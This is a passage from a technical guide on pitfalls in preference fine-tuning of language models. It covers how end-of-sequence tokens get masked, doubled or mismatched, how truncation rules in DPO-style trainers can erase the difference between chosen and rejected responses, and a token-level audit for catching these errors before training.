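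A 2025 test in *test sft trainer* would not have caught the error. It pads the ids 4 and 5 with a 0 and checks that the labels are −100, 5 and −100. Both kinds of mask pass because no real token in the test has the id 0. A better test would give the last real token the same id as the padding.

Hugging Face does not specify in its current documentation which kind of mask the DPO trainer builds. Padding with EOS is harmless if the mask is based on sequence length. It is also unclear which kind of mask HALOs uses, and its early and later versions may differ. In either library, a user can check by inspecting the mask at the last real token of the shorter sequence in a padded batch.

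To keep padding distinct from the end-of-sequence token, a user can set a separate padding token on the tokenizer and pass the tokenizer to the trainer. Hugging Face has deprecated the older `pad_token` option in the DPO configuration in favour of this method. A reserved token that the model doesn't otherwise use is convenient, because adding a new token may require a larger embedding table.

### Models that stop anyway

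Some models stop correctly even though their training setup appears to mask the EOS token. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 points out that the alignment-handbook, Hugging Face's collection of training recipes, pads with EOS when a model has no padding token. By this account, the end tokens in the chat template get the label −100 and contribute nothing to the gradient. Yet both the supervised model and its DPO version seemed able to end each turn.

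PereLluis13 asked whether the developers had done something to prevent the problem, but nobody replied. One possible explanation is that the EOS token was in the loss after all. The code may have masked by length, or packed the examples to avoid padding and copied the labels without a padding mask.

Another explanation is that the model had already learned to stop during pretraining. Pretraining data commonly has EOS tokens between documents, and a base model can also predict EOS at the end of a chat answer. An id-based mask wouldn't directly remove this behavior, because it leaves the position after the answer untrained, so the model doesn't learn to write anything else there. This explanation is less likely when the chat format ends its turns with a token the base model has never seen. Measuring the probability of the end token after finished answers, before and after supervised training,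 would help separate the two explanations. A large rise would suggest that the token was in the loss.

### Reward models and unfinished samples in PPO

EOS errors matter more for a reward model than for DPO. DPO spreads its signal over all response tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues take a single score from their reward model at the EOS token. Their code locates that token by finding the first padding token and moving back one position.

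If EOS were also the padding token, this search would find the real EOS token first and read the score one position too early. In one of the paper's examples, the score is 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark before it, and −1.83 at the word before that. Training never uses the scores before the EOS token, and they are nearly always negative. In a chat format that ends every message with the EOS token, the search would stop even earlier, at the end of the first message in the prompt.

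PPO also has to deal with samples that contain no EOS token. Huang and colleagues describe a method that they call the EOS trick:

1. The model always generates a fixed number of tokens, 53 in their setup.
2. The code replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding.
3. The reward model scores the result.
4. If the sample has no EOS token, the code ignores that score and uses −1.

They suspect that OpenAI's original summarisation work did the same. The trick gives every sample a defined score and encourages the model to finish within the limit.

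However, a score of −1 is a penalty only if a finished summary would have scored higher. Huang and colleagues shift the reward so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, but individual scores vary widely. For the post in their table of samples, the supervised model's finished summary scores −3.42 and the reference summary scores −1.66. During PPO training, an unfinished summary of such a post would score −1, which is better than either. A fixed penalty below the usual range of scores would avoid this.

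DPO has no corresponding step. If a script samples responses with a token limit and saves only their text, the trainer may append an EOS token to an answer that the limit cut off. This is reasonable for a rejected response, because DPO makes the model less likely to stop there, but for a chosen response it trains the model to stop mid-sentence. The script should record why each sample ended and remove chosen responses that reached the limit.

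### Two EOS tokens

A second EOS token usually appears because the chat template ends the assistant's message with one and the trainer then appends another without checking. Matrenok and colleagues found this in TRL's DPO code, and it was still there when they wrote in 2025. EasyDeL's port of that code also applies the template and then appends EOS whether or not one is already present.

Hugging Face has since refactored the DPO trainer. Its documentation describes applying the template and tokenizing, but not whether the trainer checks for an existing EOS token, so users may need to look at the last few token ids of a processed example. With Qwen's ChatML template, a trainer that checks only the last token would still add a second EOS, because the template puts a line break after the first.

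In plain DPO, a duplicated EOS token is probably the least harmful EOS error. Generation stops at the first EOS token, so the model never generates the second. The second tokens also contribute little to the DPO loss, because they follow similar contexts in the chosen and rejected responses and their contributions mostly cancel. Supervised training wastes a little of its signal on the duplicate, but the first EOS token is still in the loss.

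ORPO is more vulnerable to a doubled EOS token. If the model assigns the second EOS token a probability of 0.001, because two in a row never appeared in its earlier training, the log odds ratio in the running example falls from 2.01 to 1.06. The supervised term also trains the model to raise the probability of a token it will never have to generate.

Sometimes the two tokens are different and the second is deliberate. The template discussed in *Why is EOS token added at the end of chat template?* closed each message with an end-of-turn token and added an end-of-text token at the end of the conversation. The model's developers explained that the extra token was for fine-tuning, and removed it from the template.

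Here the end-of-text token was also the padding token. When a user left out the generation prompt, generation failed on every input because the software treated the final token as right padding. After the developers replied, another user asked which token to train on, since the model card showed the end-of-turn token at inference, but got no answer. The safest choice is to keep the end-of-turn token in the loss, because the model has to produce it in use.

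### Different tokens in training and generation

A model can learn to end its responses correctly and still run on if the generation software stops only at a different token. Matrenok and colleagues found this in popular released models whose developers had used one EOS token in pretraining and another in post-training, but left the pretraining token in the configuration file. The paper's example is the Magpie-Align models, which were trained with Axolotl. With the default settings, these models generated sequences that did not end.

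This error can occur in the Llama 3 family. Its template ends messages with the end-of-turn token, as in the Llama 3.1 version quoted in *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*. But in *Updated chat_template*, AswanthCManoj reports a configuration that sets the end-of-text token as EOS. AswanthCManoj proposes using the configured EOS token in the template.

That change makes the two settings agree, but it is right only for a model that has not yet learned the chat format. A finished chat model already produces the end-of-turn token, so its template should stay as it is. The generation settings should include that token instead, which requires no retraining.

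A mismatch between the tokenizer's EOS token and the template's end-of-turn token does not by itself affect the supervised loss or the DPO loss, as long as the training data ends with the template's token. But trainers often take the EOS token from the tokenizer, and with the wrong setting, they append an end-of-text token after the end-of-turn token. If the dataset is plain text, the end-of-text token may be the only ending the model sees.

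The mismatch can also damage preference data before training starts. If a script samples responses with the wrong stop token, the answers continue past their proper end, perhaps into an invented user message. An annotator may then reject a good answer because of the extra text. The cause is often hard to see because decoding software can omit special tokens from the displayed text.

When the Hugging Face function `clone_chat_template` copies a template to a base model, it also sets the EOS token to the same value in the tokenizer and the model, which prevents the mismatch.

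### An end marker split into ordinary tokens

The tokenizer may also encode the end marker as plain text. Stopwolf, in *EOS not tokenized correctly*, found this after training a base model with ChatML. The tokenizer split the marker into seven ordinary tokens when it came directly after "2 × 3 = 6", but produced the correct single token, 32000, when a space separated them. Both versions decode to the same marker, so a printed example looks right.

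This error can affect both stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to produce the marker as several tokens. The generation software uses token 32000 as its stop signal, so the marker appears in the answer as visible text and the model keeps generating.

If only the DPO stage has the error, the supervised model probably gives the first of the seven pieces a low probability, because it learned to produce token 32000 there. Most of the later pieces are easy to predict once the first has appeared. DPO then adjusts the probability of starting to spell the marker, and the real EOS token never enters the loss. In SimPO, the seven tokens also dilute short responses, as the table above shows.

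Registering the marker as a special token in the tokenizer should fix the error. The test has to place the marker directly after ordinary text, because testing it alone or after a space could miss the problem. In Stopwolf's example, the added space does not produce a separate token, so a template that writes a space before the marker would also produce the right ids. This workaround would be fragile because another tokenizer might encode the space separately.

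### Evidence on the cost

None of these sources isolates the effect of an EOS error in preference training. Matrenok and colleagues write that the pitfalls in their appendix cause non-negligible differences in performance, but they give no figure for any single pitfall. Reports of supervised models that never stop generating are convincing because the failure is obvious, but the effect of a missing or doubled token in DPO alone is much less certain.

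Other problems in the same appendix would make a small effect hard to measure. A bug in Hugging Face's Transformers library made the reported gradient norm grow with the number of accumulation steps, the small batches that a trainer combines to simulate a large one. Errors in how libraries added up losses across those steps returned after earlier fixes. Evaluation settings also differ between papers. For the same Llama 3 8B model on AlpacaEval, one paper always used the most probable token, with a repetition penalty, while another sampled at a temperature of 0.9. Unequal tuning can also favour a new method, since Meng, Xia and Chen tried four times as many hyperparameters for SimPO as for DPO.

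Matrenok and colleagues also found that DPO's loss, margins and accuracy did not reliably predict how well a model performed when it generated its own answers. They say the code bases that try to serve the most users and use cases have the most bugs, because they frequently add new features and, with them, new errors.

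## Truncation that removes the difference between the two responses

Memory use grows with sequence length, so most training runs set a length limit. When a preference pair exceeds the limit, the code removes tokens from the prompt, the responses or both. This can delete the only tokens that differ between the two responses, all tokens of both responses, or the EOS token of just one. The outcome depends on the library's truncation rule as much as on the data.

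### How libraries decide what to cut

The original DPO repository shortens the prompt first and cuts the responses only if the sequence is still too long. In a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.datasets._preference*, a developer describes this order and adds that torchtune differs from it. The early version of HALOs draws on the DPO repository and probably truncates in the same order.

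In 2024, Hugging Face used the same order in version 0.8.6 of TRL. The user set one limit for the whole sequence and another for the prompt. Cerebras documents a similar rule. Its software first cuts as much as necessary from the prompt, then removes tokens from the end of the response, and skips the example if it is still too long.

By 2025, TRL also had separate limits for the prompt and the response. One case in *test dpo trainer* allows four tokens for the prompt and one for the response. The expected output for " blue" is the single id 4171, without the EOS token that normally follows it, so a trainer that cuts off the EOS token passes the test.

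The current TRL trainer has only one limit, `max_length`, which covers the prompt and response together. According to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, the developers removed the separate limits, and users should filter or shorten long examples before training. Hugging Face still supports only one truncation mode, `keep_start`. The `keep_end` mode is deprecated and will be removed in version 2.0.0. The documentation gives no reason for these changes, but `keep_end` has two serious faults, described below, which may be why it is being removed.

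The same mode name can also mean different things in different code bases. At Cerebras, keep_start and keep_end apply only to the prompt, and any truncation of the response removes its end. In TRL 0.16.0, keep_end applied to the whole sequence. Copying a setting from one code base to another may therefore change which tokens are removed. For a rule that shortens the prompt first, keep_end is usually better, because keep_start would remove the user's latest question and the markers that open the assistant's turn.

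### A difference that lies beyond the limit

Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and each response has 900. The two responses agree for their first 750 tokens and differ after that. Each sequence has 1,200 tokens, which is 176 more than TRL's default limit of 1,024. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Prompt tokens kept | Response tokens kept | Does the difference survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, keep_start (current TRL) | 300 | 724 | no |
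| One limit, keep_end | 124 | 900 | yes |
| Separate limits of 512 and 512 | 300 | 512 | no |
| Prompt first, with a prompt limit of 512 | 300 | at most 724 | no |
| Prompt first, as much as needed (Cerebras) | 124 | 900 | yes |

With keep_start, truncation leaves two identical 724-token responses, so their log-ratios cancel in the DPO loss. The pair gives no gradient, and its loss stays at $\log 2$, about 0.693, however much the model changes.

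In general, if the prompt has $n$ tokens, the responses share an opening of $c$ tokens and the limit is $L$, a difference survives keep_start only when

$$n + c < L$$

In the example, $n + c$ is 1,050. The condition doesn't depend on the total length of the responses, so two 5,000-token responses that differ from the first word still give the model something to learn from, while a pair just over the limit may not.

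The effect on other losses varies:

| Loss | Value on the identical pair | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | none |
| IPO with a target of 5 | 25 | none |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 1$ | 1.31 | none |
| ORPO | supervised loss plus the weighted odds-ratio term | from the supervised term only |
| KTO | one desirable and one undesirable copy of the same text | cancels if the copies have equal weights and are in the same batch |

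Such pairs also distort the metrics. Hugging Face counts a pair as correct in the reward accuracy only if the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. If 10% of the pairs have identical responses after truncation, the accuracy can't rise above 90%.

In some kinds of preference data, the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. A script may create the rejected response by changing one line of a correct program, or sample two endings for the same partial solution. An editor may correct a single error in a long answer. These methods produce precise comparisons, but the difference can appear late in the responses.

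### A prompt that fills the limit

Now suppose the prompt has 1,100 tokens, which already exceeds the limit. Under keep_start, the code cuts the prompt's last 76 tokens and every response token, so the loss mask contains only zeros.

In DPO, the sum over an empty set of tokens is zero for both responses, so the loss is again 0.693 with no gradient. A length-normalised loss divides that zero by a token count of zero, which gives NaN ("not a number") in PyTorch. SimPO and TRL's `sigmoid_norm` option both have this problem unless the code handles empty responses separately.

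ORPO can fail even if the code replaces the empty average with zero. An average log-probability of zero corresponds to a probability $p$ of 1, which makes the odds $p/(1-p)$ infinite. The odds-ratio term then subtracts one infinity from another and returns NaN. Because the trainer averages the loss over a batch, one such pair makes the batch loss NaN, and the update can then corrupt the model's weights.

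The default settings can hide this. Hugging Face's trainer turns on `logging_nan_inf_filter`, which replaces NaN values in the logged loss but doesn't repair the gradient.

A prompt slightly shorter than the limit causes no NaN, but the pair contributes little to training. With a 1,024-token limit, a 1,000-token prompt leaves room for only 24 tokens of each response, which may contain just a greeting and a restatement of the question. The pair still produces a gradient, so it looks like a normal example.

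The older rules would have prevented this. With a prompt limit of 512, a 1,100-token prompt loses 588 tokens, and a 200-token response fits completely. Now that TRL has no prompt limit, users need to follow Hugging Face's advice about preparing long prompts. Otherwise, long documents and conversations contribute little or nothing to the run, and the model learns its preferences mainly from short prompts.

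### Keeping the end when the responses differ in length

The keep_end mode saves the ends of the responses by removing tokens from the beginning of the sequence. It works in the example of two 900-token responses because both sequences lose the same 176 prompt tokens. Responses of unequal length are a different matter. With a prompt of 600 tokens and a limit of 1,024, the result could be:

| | Response tokens | Full sequence | Prompt tokens removed | Prompt tokens kept |
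|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 500 | 1,100 | 76 | 524 |
| Rejected | 900 | 1,500 | 476 | 124 |

DPO's derivation requires both responses to answer the same prompt, and after truncation they no longer do. If the prompt starts with an instruction and continues with a long document, both sequences lose at least part of the instruction, and the rejected response follows only the last part of the document. The loss terms for any opening words that the two responses share also stop cancelling, because those words now have different contexts.

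DPO's loss still starts at 0.693, but SimPO has no reference model, so its loss changes immediately. Suppose both responses have an average log-probability of −1.0 with the full prompt, and the missing context lowers the rejected average to −1.3. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.91. The rejected response seems worse only because the model has less information to predict it from.

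A second fault affected even sequences shorter than the limit. *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, by jdebaer, traces it to TRL 0.16.0, where the trainer padded the batch before cutting it to the last 1,024 columns. If the longest sequence in a batch has 2,100 tokens and a short one has 900, padding on the right leaves the short sequence in columns 1 to 900. The trainer then keeps only columns 1,077 to 2,100, which contain only padding for the short sequence.

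jdebaer noticed this because the average logits in the log became NaN. The response log-probability, on the other hand, became zero and entered the loss as an ordinary number. jdebaer asked whether the error was harmless. In DPO it isn't, if only one response of the pair disappears. When the chosen response is the missing one, its log-ratio is zero under every setting of the parameters, and the loss becomes

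$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

When the chosen response is missing, training only lowers the probability of the rejected one, and when the rejected response is missing, training only raises the probability of the chosen one. jdebaer planned to look for pairs with a log-probability of exactly zero and drop them. Truncating before padding removes the cause, and Hugging Face now requires custom batching code to do this.

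### Learning from the opening alone

More often, truncation leaves some difference between the responses but removes the one that decided the preference. The annotator or answer-checking program judged the full responses, but the model is trained on that judgment with only their openings.

For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem might each be 1,400 tokens long, after a 100-token prompt. Both use a valid method, but one drops a minus sign at token 1,200 and reaches the wrong result. With keep_start, only the first 924 tokens of each solution remain, and neither contains an error. DPO still trains the model to prefer one over the other, but they now differ only in wording, notation or the order of the steps. If the rejected solution was explained more clearly, training discourages the clearer explanation.

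The same problem occurs with code. If the rejected function's only error is that it returns the wrong variable on its last line, truncating both responses before that line leaves no error in either. The loss then acts on the remaining differences, such as variable names and comments.

The log-ratio shows what is missing. Let $a$ be the part of a response that survives and $b$ the part that truncation removes:

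$$\rho(y) = \rho(a \mid x) + \rho(b \mid x, a)$$

The truncated loss uses only the first term. It raises the probability of every answer that starts with the chosen opening, including answers that go on to make the mistake.

Preference labels based on the full responses can still be useful when truncation leaves only the openings. Suppose a model's sampled solutions are correct 60% of the time with opening A and 40% of the time with opening B. Among pairs that contain one solution with each opening, exactly one of them correct, the solution with opening A is preferred in 69%. The labels therefore favor the better opening on average, but 31% of them favor the worse one. If the openings are equally good, the labels are random. The model can also learn any feature that happens to correlate with correct answers, such as a particular layout.

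Some experiments suggest that the opening of a response is often enough for preference training. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the responses in several preference datasets at various points, then trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. Models trained on the first half of the tokens or fewer did about as well as models trained on full responses, and sometimes better. On the Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2 dataset, a reward model did better when trained on a 40% truncated version than on the complete data. The paper concludes that much of the preference signal comes early in a response.

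That conclusion is plausible for general chat, where tone, relevance and a refusal to answer are usually visible in the first sentences. It may not hold for a dataset in which a test or a final number decides the label. Cutting at a fixed percentage also avoids one problem with a length limit, which can leave a response empty when its prompt is long.

*Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) used a fixed cut on purpose. In DPO training on a model that reads images, it compared limits of 70, 90 and 110 response tokens with no limit. The scores on ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, were as follows when the model answered directly, without written reasoning:

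| Training | ChartQA score, direct answers |
|---|---|
| Supervised model before DPO | 76.1 |
| DPO, responses cut to 70 tokens | 76.5 |
| DPO, responses cut to 90 tokens | 76.2 |
| DPO, responses cut to 110 tokens | 76.7 |
| DPO, no truncation | 75.9 |

The paper reports that truncation helped, and its later DPO experiments use a limit of 90 tokens. But the best and worst DPO scores here differ by only 0.8 points, and direct answers are weak evidence of the quality of longer reasoning. If the gain is real, one possible reason is that a short limit gives most responses the same length, so the model can't use length to tell the chosen response from the rejected one. A general limit of 1,024 tokens wouldn't make the lengths equal, so it wouldn't have this benefit.

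### When only one response loses its EOS token

Truncating a response from the right removes its EOS token if the code added the token before truncating. If both responses are too long, DPO loses its direct signal about stopping, as it does when a dataset has no EOS tokens. If only one is too long, that signal comes only from the other response.

Suppose a 300-token prompt has a chosen response of 1,000 tokens and a rejected one of 400. At a limit of 1,024, keep_start leaves 724 tokens of the chosen response and all of the rejected one. Truncation therefore removes the chosen response's EOS term from the loss but keeps the rejected one's. DPO then makes the model less likely to stop after the rejected answer, without also making it more likely to stop after the chosen one. If the rejected response is the long one, only the chosen response keeps its EOS term, so the pair only encourages stopping.

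Over a dataset, the result depends on whether chosen or rejected responses exceed the limit more often. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 100 have only the chosen response over the limit and 40 have only the rejected one. The remaining pairs keep both EOS tokens or lose both. If all the pushes are equally strong at the start of training, the pairs with two EOS tokens balance out, and the 100 pushes against stopping exceed the 40 toward it by 60. Annotators often prefer longer answers, so an imbalance in this direction is likely.

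KTO has the same imbalance, because it raises the probability of EOS only on desirable responses that still contain it. A supervised term, as in ORPO, never trains the model to end a long answer, because every chosen response over the limit has lost its ending. Adding EOS after truncation would be worse for both, because the model would learn to stop mid-sentence.

### Long outputs have another cause too

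DPO also learns a preference for length from the labels, so truncation is not the only possible cause when a DPO model writes too much. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on the Reddit summaries with $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. The answers were on average significantly longer than both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers. Adding a length penalty to DPO kept the answers much closer in length to those of the supervised model.

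Truncation is unlikely to explain why the models' summaries became wordy. Huang and colleagues found no response longer than 169 tokens in the same preference dataset, so nearly all of these responses kept their EOS tokens unless the training runs used an unusually low length limit.

Huang and colleagues suspected that a missing EOS token makes the problem worse, but they were writing about supervised training with the EOS token masked as padding, and they didn't measure the change in length. Neither paper includes a comparison that separates the effect of truncating the EOS token from the effect of length bias in the labels.

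An experiment could separate a learned preference for length from a weakened EOS signal by training two models on the same pairs and text. One model's training data would keep every EOS token, while the other's would omit the token from long chosen responses only. Because the labels would be identical, any difference in output length would come from the missing tokens. The long outputs would also help identify the cause, because a preference for length should produce longer answers that still end properly, whereas a weakened EOS signal should produce answers that continue after they are complete.

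### How many pairs a limit affects

The share of affected pairs varies widely between datasets. In the Reddit data, Huang and colleagues found a median length of 32 tokens for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones. With prompts of at most 512 tokens, the training sequences fit in 638 tokens, including padding. A limit of 1,024 tokens would therefore cut nothing, but a limit of 512 would remove most or all of the summary after the longest posts.

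The same dataset includes a validation set based on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with sequences padded to 2,021 tokens. That length reflects the longest examples, so at least one exceeds 1,024 tokens, but it doesn't show how many do. If an article filled the 1,024-token limit by itself, truncation would remove its summaries entirely.

These counts come from the Pythia tokenizer, and another tokenizer would give somewhat different ones. Truncation probably affects reasoning data far more, since a single solution can be thousands of tokens long. Hugging Face provides a tool that plots the distribution of lengths in a dataset, which helps when choosing a limit.

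### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | everything | memory |
| Drop pairs that are too long | the accuracy of the remaining pairs | long examples disappear from the data |
| Shorten the prompt by paragraph | both responses, and readable prompts | missing information |
| Cut the prompt from the left | both responses | lost instructions, and possibly unequal prompts |

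**Raising the limit** is the only remedy that loses no text. Much of the extra memory goes to the logits, one number per vocabulary entry at every position. Qwen3 has about 151,000 vocabulary entries, so the logits for one pair at 1,024 tokens per sequence take about 1.2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and twice that at 2,048. The trainer pads each batch only to its longest sequence, so batches of short examples don't become slower, but peak memory use still rises, and one long pair can exhaust the memory.

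According to Hugging Face, the Liger Kernel, a set of optimised GPU routines, cuts memory use by 60%. With the DPO trainer, it supports only one loss type at a time and doesn't work with precomputed reference scores. Padding-free batching, which joins the sequences of a batch into one, also reduces memory use but requires FlashAttention 2 or 3. Setting `max_length` to `None` turns truncation off, which Hugging Face recommends for models that process images.

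Packing is a common way to handle long examples in supervised training, but it doesn't help with preference pairs. TRL can split a long example into chunks that together keep every token, but only for supervised fine-tuning. If a preference pair were split this way, later chunks would have neither the prompt nor their own label. torchtune raises an error if a user tries to pack preference data.

**Dropping pairs** is the simplest choice when memory is limited. If truncation would make the two responses in a pair identical, removing the pair loses no training signal in DPO, because it would have no gradient. Removing other pairs is riskier, because long examples differ systematically from short ones, and a model trained without them may be weaker on long documents or multi-step problems. With KTO, a script that drops single responses instead of whole pairs can also change the balance between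 desirable and undesirable examples.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives zero weight to any sampled answer that reaches the length limit without an EOS token. Otherwise, the penalty for an unfinished answer would also fall on the correct tokens before the cut. A softer variant subtracts a penalty that grows as the answer approaches the limit. As with truncated responses in DPO, the score doesn't match the text that remains. The parallel is imperfect because the annotator in DPO usually saw a finished answer, while in reinforcement learning the model never finished one.

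I'd be wary of any dropping rule that looks only at total length.

 

Dropping every pair with a truncated response would also discard long answers to general chat questions, where the preference may depend mostly on the openings. For mathematics and code, where the label often depends on the end of the response, dropping these pairs is safer.

**Shortening the prompt by paragraph** avoids cutting a sentence in half. Huang and colleagues limited their prompts to 512 tokens. If a post was too long, their code removed everything after its last line break. In their example, the code cut a post from 519 tokens to 449, although removing 7 would have met the limit. The prompt still ended with "TL;DR:", and both summaries followed the same text.

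After the post is shortened, the summaries still describe the original. In the example, the missing paragraph tells how the story ended, so a chosen summary that mentions the ending would contain facts that the prompt doesn't. Training on many such pairs might encourage the model to invent details. A post without line breaks also needs another method. In a chat, the closest equivalent is to remove the oldest complete messages while keeping the system message.

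Cutting from the left protects the response in supervised training. In *CodeForge-MA*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write programs with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and cut longer examples from the beginning to keep the assistant's answer. Their ablations cover loss masking and six other components but not the direction of truncation, so they don't measure its benefit.

In their format, the system message comes first and names the programming language for the solution. Truncating from the left removes that instruction first, and the model may then be trained on a Rust program as the answer to a problem that no longer asks for Rust. An answer longer than the limit would also lose its beginning.

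For preference pairs, the script should calculate the cut from the longer response and apply it to both copies of the prompt. In the earlier example with responses of 500 and 900 tokens, both copies would then keep the last 124 prompt tokens. The chosen response loses 400 tokens of context that would have fitted, but the two responses still answer the same prompt. Keeping the system message and cutting only from the middle of the prompt would also preserve the instructions.

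## Finding these errors before and during training

Inspecting the token ids before training and the model's generated text afterwards is more useful than checking that a DPO run's loss starts at 0.693. Nearly every dataset passes that common first check, including one full of wrong templates, cut-off answers and empty responses.

### What the starting loss can show

A starting loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, confirms only that the trained model and the reference model agree, which they do before the first update even if the tokens are wrong.

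The starting loss changes if the reference score was computed on a different token string from the policy's score, for example because the reference scores were stored before the template changed or the text was re-encoded. It also changes if the reference is a different checkpoint or dropout is left on.

These errors can change the starting loss only slightly. Suppose the errors in the log-ratio difference average zero across pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. The loss starts near 0.81 if their standard deviation is 10, but at 0.698 if it is 2, which is easy to overlook because the loss without errors is 0.693. The largest absolute log-ratio in the first batch is a more sensitive test because it should be zero apart from rounding.

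By default, Hugging Face's DPO trainer logs an average over every ten steps, so the first figure includes batches that the model scored after up to nine updates. Turning on `logging_first_step` logs the first step separately, which shows the starting value.

Other losses with a reference model also have fixed starting values, such as 25 for IPO with a target of 5. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, so their starting loss depends on the tokens. In the running example, SimPO's loss is 0.18 with the EOS token and 0.05 without it. If the starting loss on a fixed batch changes after a library upgrade, the tokens or the mask have probably changed, but you can't tell from the loss which version is right.

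### An audit of the processed dataset

The audit below needs no model. It should read batches from the trainer's own data loader, after truncation and padding, because some libraries build the loss mask only at that stage.

```
BEGIN = the beginning-of-sequence token, if the model uses one
END   = the tokens at which the inference software stops

for each pair, with padding removed:
    for each side (chosen, rejected):
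        prompt = tokens before the first 1 in the loss mask
                 (all tokens if the mask has no 1)
        kept   = tokens with a 1 in the loss mask

    1. print prompt and kept, decoded separately, with their ids
    2. PROMPTS DIFFER   if the two prompts are unequal
    3. NOT AS DEPLOYED  if either prompt differs from the ids
                        that the inference software sends
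    4. BEGIN COUNT      if either sequence has more or fewer than one BEGIN
       END COUNT        if either kept part has more or fewer than one END
    5. EMPTY            if either kept part is empty
       IDENTICAL        otherwise, if the two full sequences are equal
    6. ONE-SIDED END    if exactly one kept part finishes with END
```

The counts in test 4 apply to single-message responses. For a model without a beginning token, the expected count of that token is zero. If the template writes a line break after the end token, test 6 should ignore that line break.

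### Nine invented pairs

The batch below has a limit of ten tokens per sequence and uses keep_start. B is the beginning token, U and A are the user and assistant role markers, and E is the end token. The inference software sends B, U, the question, E and A. Pair 1 is correct, and each of the others has one planted error.

| Pair | Tokens before the response | Chosen, kept | Rejected, kept | Planted error |
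|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B U sky? E A | It is blue . E | It is green . E | none |
| 2 | B B U sum? E A | 4 . E | 5 . E | doubled beginning token |
| 3 | B careful U day? E A (chosen); B careless U day? E A (rejected) | Monday . E | Friday . E | different system messages |
| 4 | B U color? E A Blue (chosen); B U color? E A Red (rejected) | . E | . E | mask starts one token late |
| 5 | B U capital? E A | Lima . E E | Quito . E E | second end token |
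| 6 | B U total? E A | First add the two numbers | First add the two numbers | difference lies beyond the limit |
| 7 | B U rain? E A | Yes , it often rains | No . E | only the chosen response is cut |
| 8 | B U Please read this long report and answer briefly | (nothing) | (nothing) | prompt fills the limit |
| 9 | B U html? E A | p> Hi E | Sure . E | chosen response lost its opening bracket |

Tests 2 to 6 give this output:

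```
pair 1   no flag
pair 2   NOT AS DEPLOYED, BEGIN COUNT
pair 3   PROMPTS DIFFER, NOT AS DEPLOYED
pair 4   PROMPTS DIFFER, NOT AS DEPLOYED
pair 5   END COUNT
pair 6   END COUNT, IDENTICAL
pair 7   END COUNT, ONE-SIDED END
pair 8   NOT AS DEPLOYED, END COUNT, EMPTY
pair 9   no flag
```

All nine pairs have a DPO loss of 0.693 at the first step. Pairs 3 and 4 get the same flags for different reasons, and pair 9 gets none, so someone still has to read the decoded text from test 1. In that text, pair 9's chosen response begins with "p>".

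The causes are in earlier sections: *Rendering messages with a chat template* for pairs 2, 3 and 9, *Where the prompt ends and the response begins* for pair 4, *End-of-sequence tokens: missing, doubled or masked* for pair 5, and *Truncation that removes the difference between the two responses* for pairs 6 to 8.

### What each test misses

**Reading decoded text** may not reveal differences in tokenization. In an example from hamel.dev, the server's tokenizer dropped a line break, which became apparent only after decoding the ids produced from the server's own string. hamel.dev therefore recommends decoding the inference data right before the model processes it. Printing each id beside its text also shows when the tokenizer has split an end marker into ordinary tokens.

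Reading a small sample can also miss rare errors. If 1% of pairs are faulty, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them 61% of the time. It helps to read the longest and shortest pairs too, because truncation affects the longest and an extraction error may leave a very short response.

**Comparing the two prompts** misses any error that both sides share, such as the doubled beginning token in pair 2. It also misses a mask that starts too late if the responses open with the same words. For example, if both responses begin with "It is" and the mask assigns those words to the prompt, the two prompts still match.

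**Comparing with the deployed prompt** catches both of these errors, but it needs the token ids that the inference software uses, which vLLM can supply through its `return_token_ids` option. Rendering the prompt again with the training script proves little, because any mistake in the script would recur. If the template inserts the current date, the comparison will flag every pair unless the date is held constant. The test doesn't examine the response, where the template may have trimmed whitespace or removed reasoning.

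**Counting beginning and end tokens** works only if the script takes the end token from the deployed generation settings. If it takes the token from the tokenizer's configuration and that configuration is wrong, it may find exactly one in each response even though generation would never stop there. The count also doesn't show whether the attention mask hides end tokens in earlier messages.

Checking for identical or empty responses misses pairs that still differ after truncation but have lost the difference that decided the label. When the label depends on a final number or a test result, every pair with a truncated response is worth inspecting, even if the remaining text differs.

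**Searching for one-sided endings** identifies the affected pairs but doesn't measure their combined effect. The script should count pairs where only the chosen response keeps its end token separately from pairs where only the rejected response does, because the two cases have opposite effects.

None of these tests detects a consistent difference in format, such as a thinking block in every chosen response and in no rejected one. A script can find such a difference by recording the two tokens at the first position where the chosen and rejected responses in each pair differ, then counting how often each combination occurs. Varied answers should produce many different combinations. If one combination accounts for most pairs, the model can probably use it to tell the responses apart without learning which answer is better.

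### Checks that libraries provide

TRL's check for prefix-preserving templates, `is_chat_template_prefix_preserving`, takes a tokenizer and returns true or false. Hugging Face uses it for tool calls, but it is also useful for preference data, where a false result means that subtracting the rendered prompt from the full conversation may give the wrong response. A true result is weaker evidence, because the function never receives the dataset and so can't detect an empty response, a second end token or a merge at the boundary.

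TRL's `get_training_chat_template` returns a patched template, or nothing if the template needs no patch. Calling it is a quick way to learn that a template needs attention, although the patched version isn't always right for preference training.

Library tests don't replace an audit of a particular dataset. For example, the 2025 TRL tests described earlier could not expose merges or a masked EOS token. Matrenok and colleagues ask open-source developers to test these cases more robustly.

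A team can write a regression test by saving the correct token ids and masks for about twenty pairs, including a long one, one with tool calls and one with an unfinished assistant message. After every change to the library, tokenizer or template, the test processes the same pairs again and fails if any id or mask entry differs. Someone has to check them by hand before they are saved, or the test will preserve any existing error.

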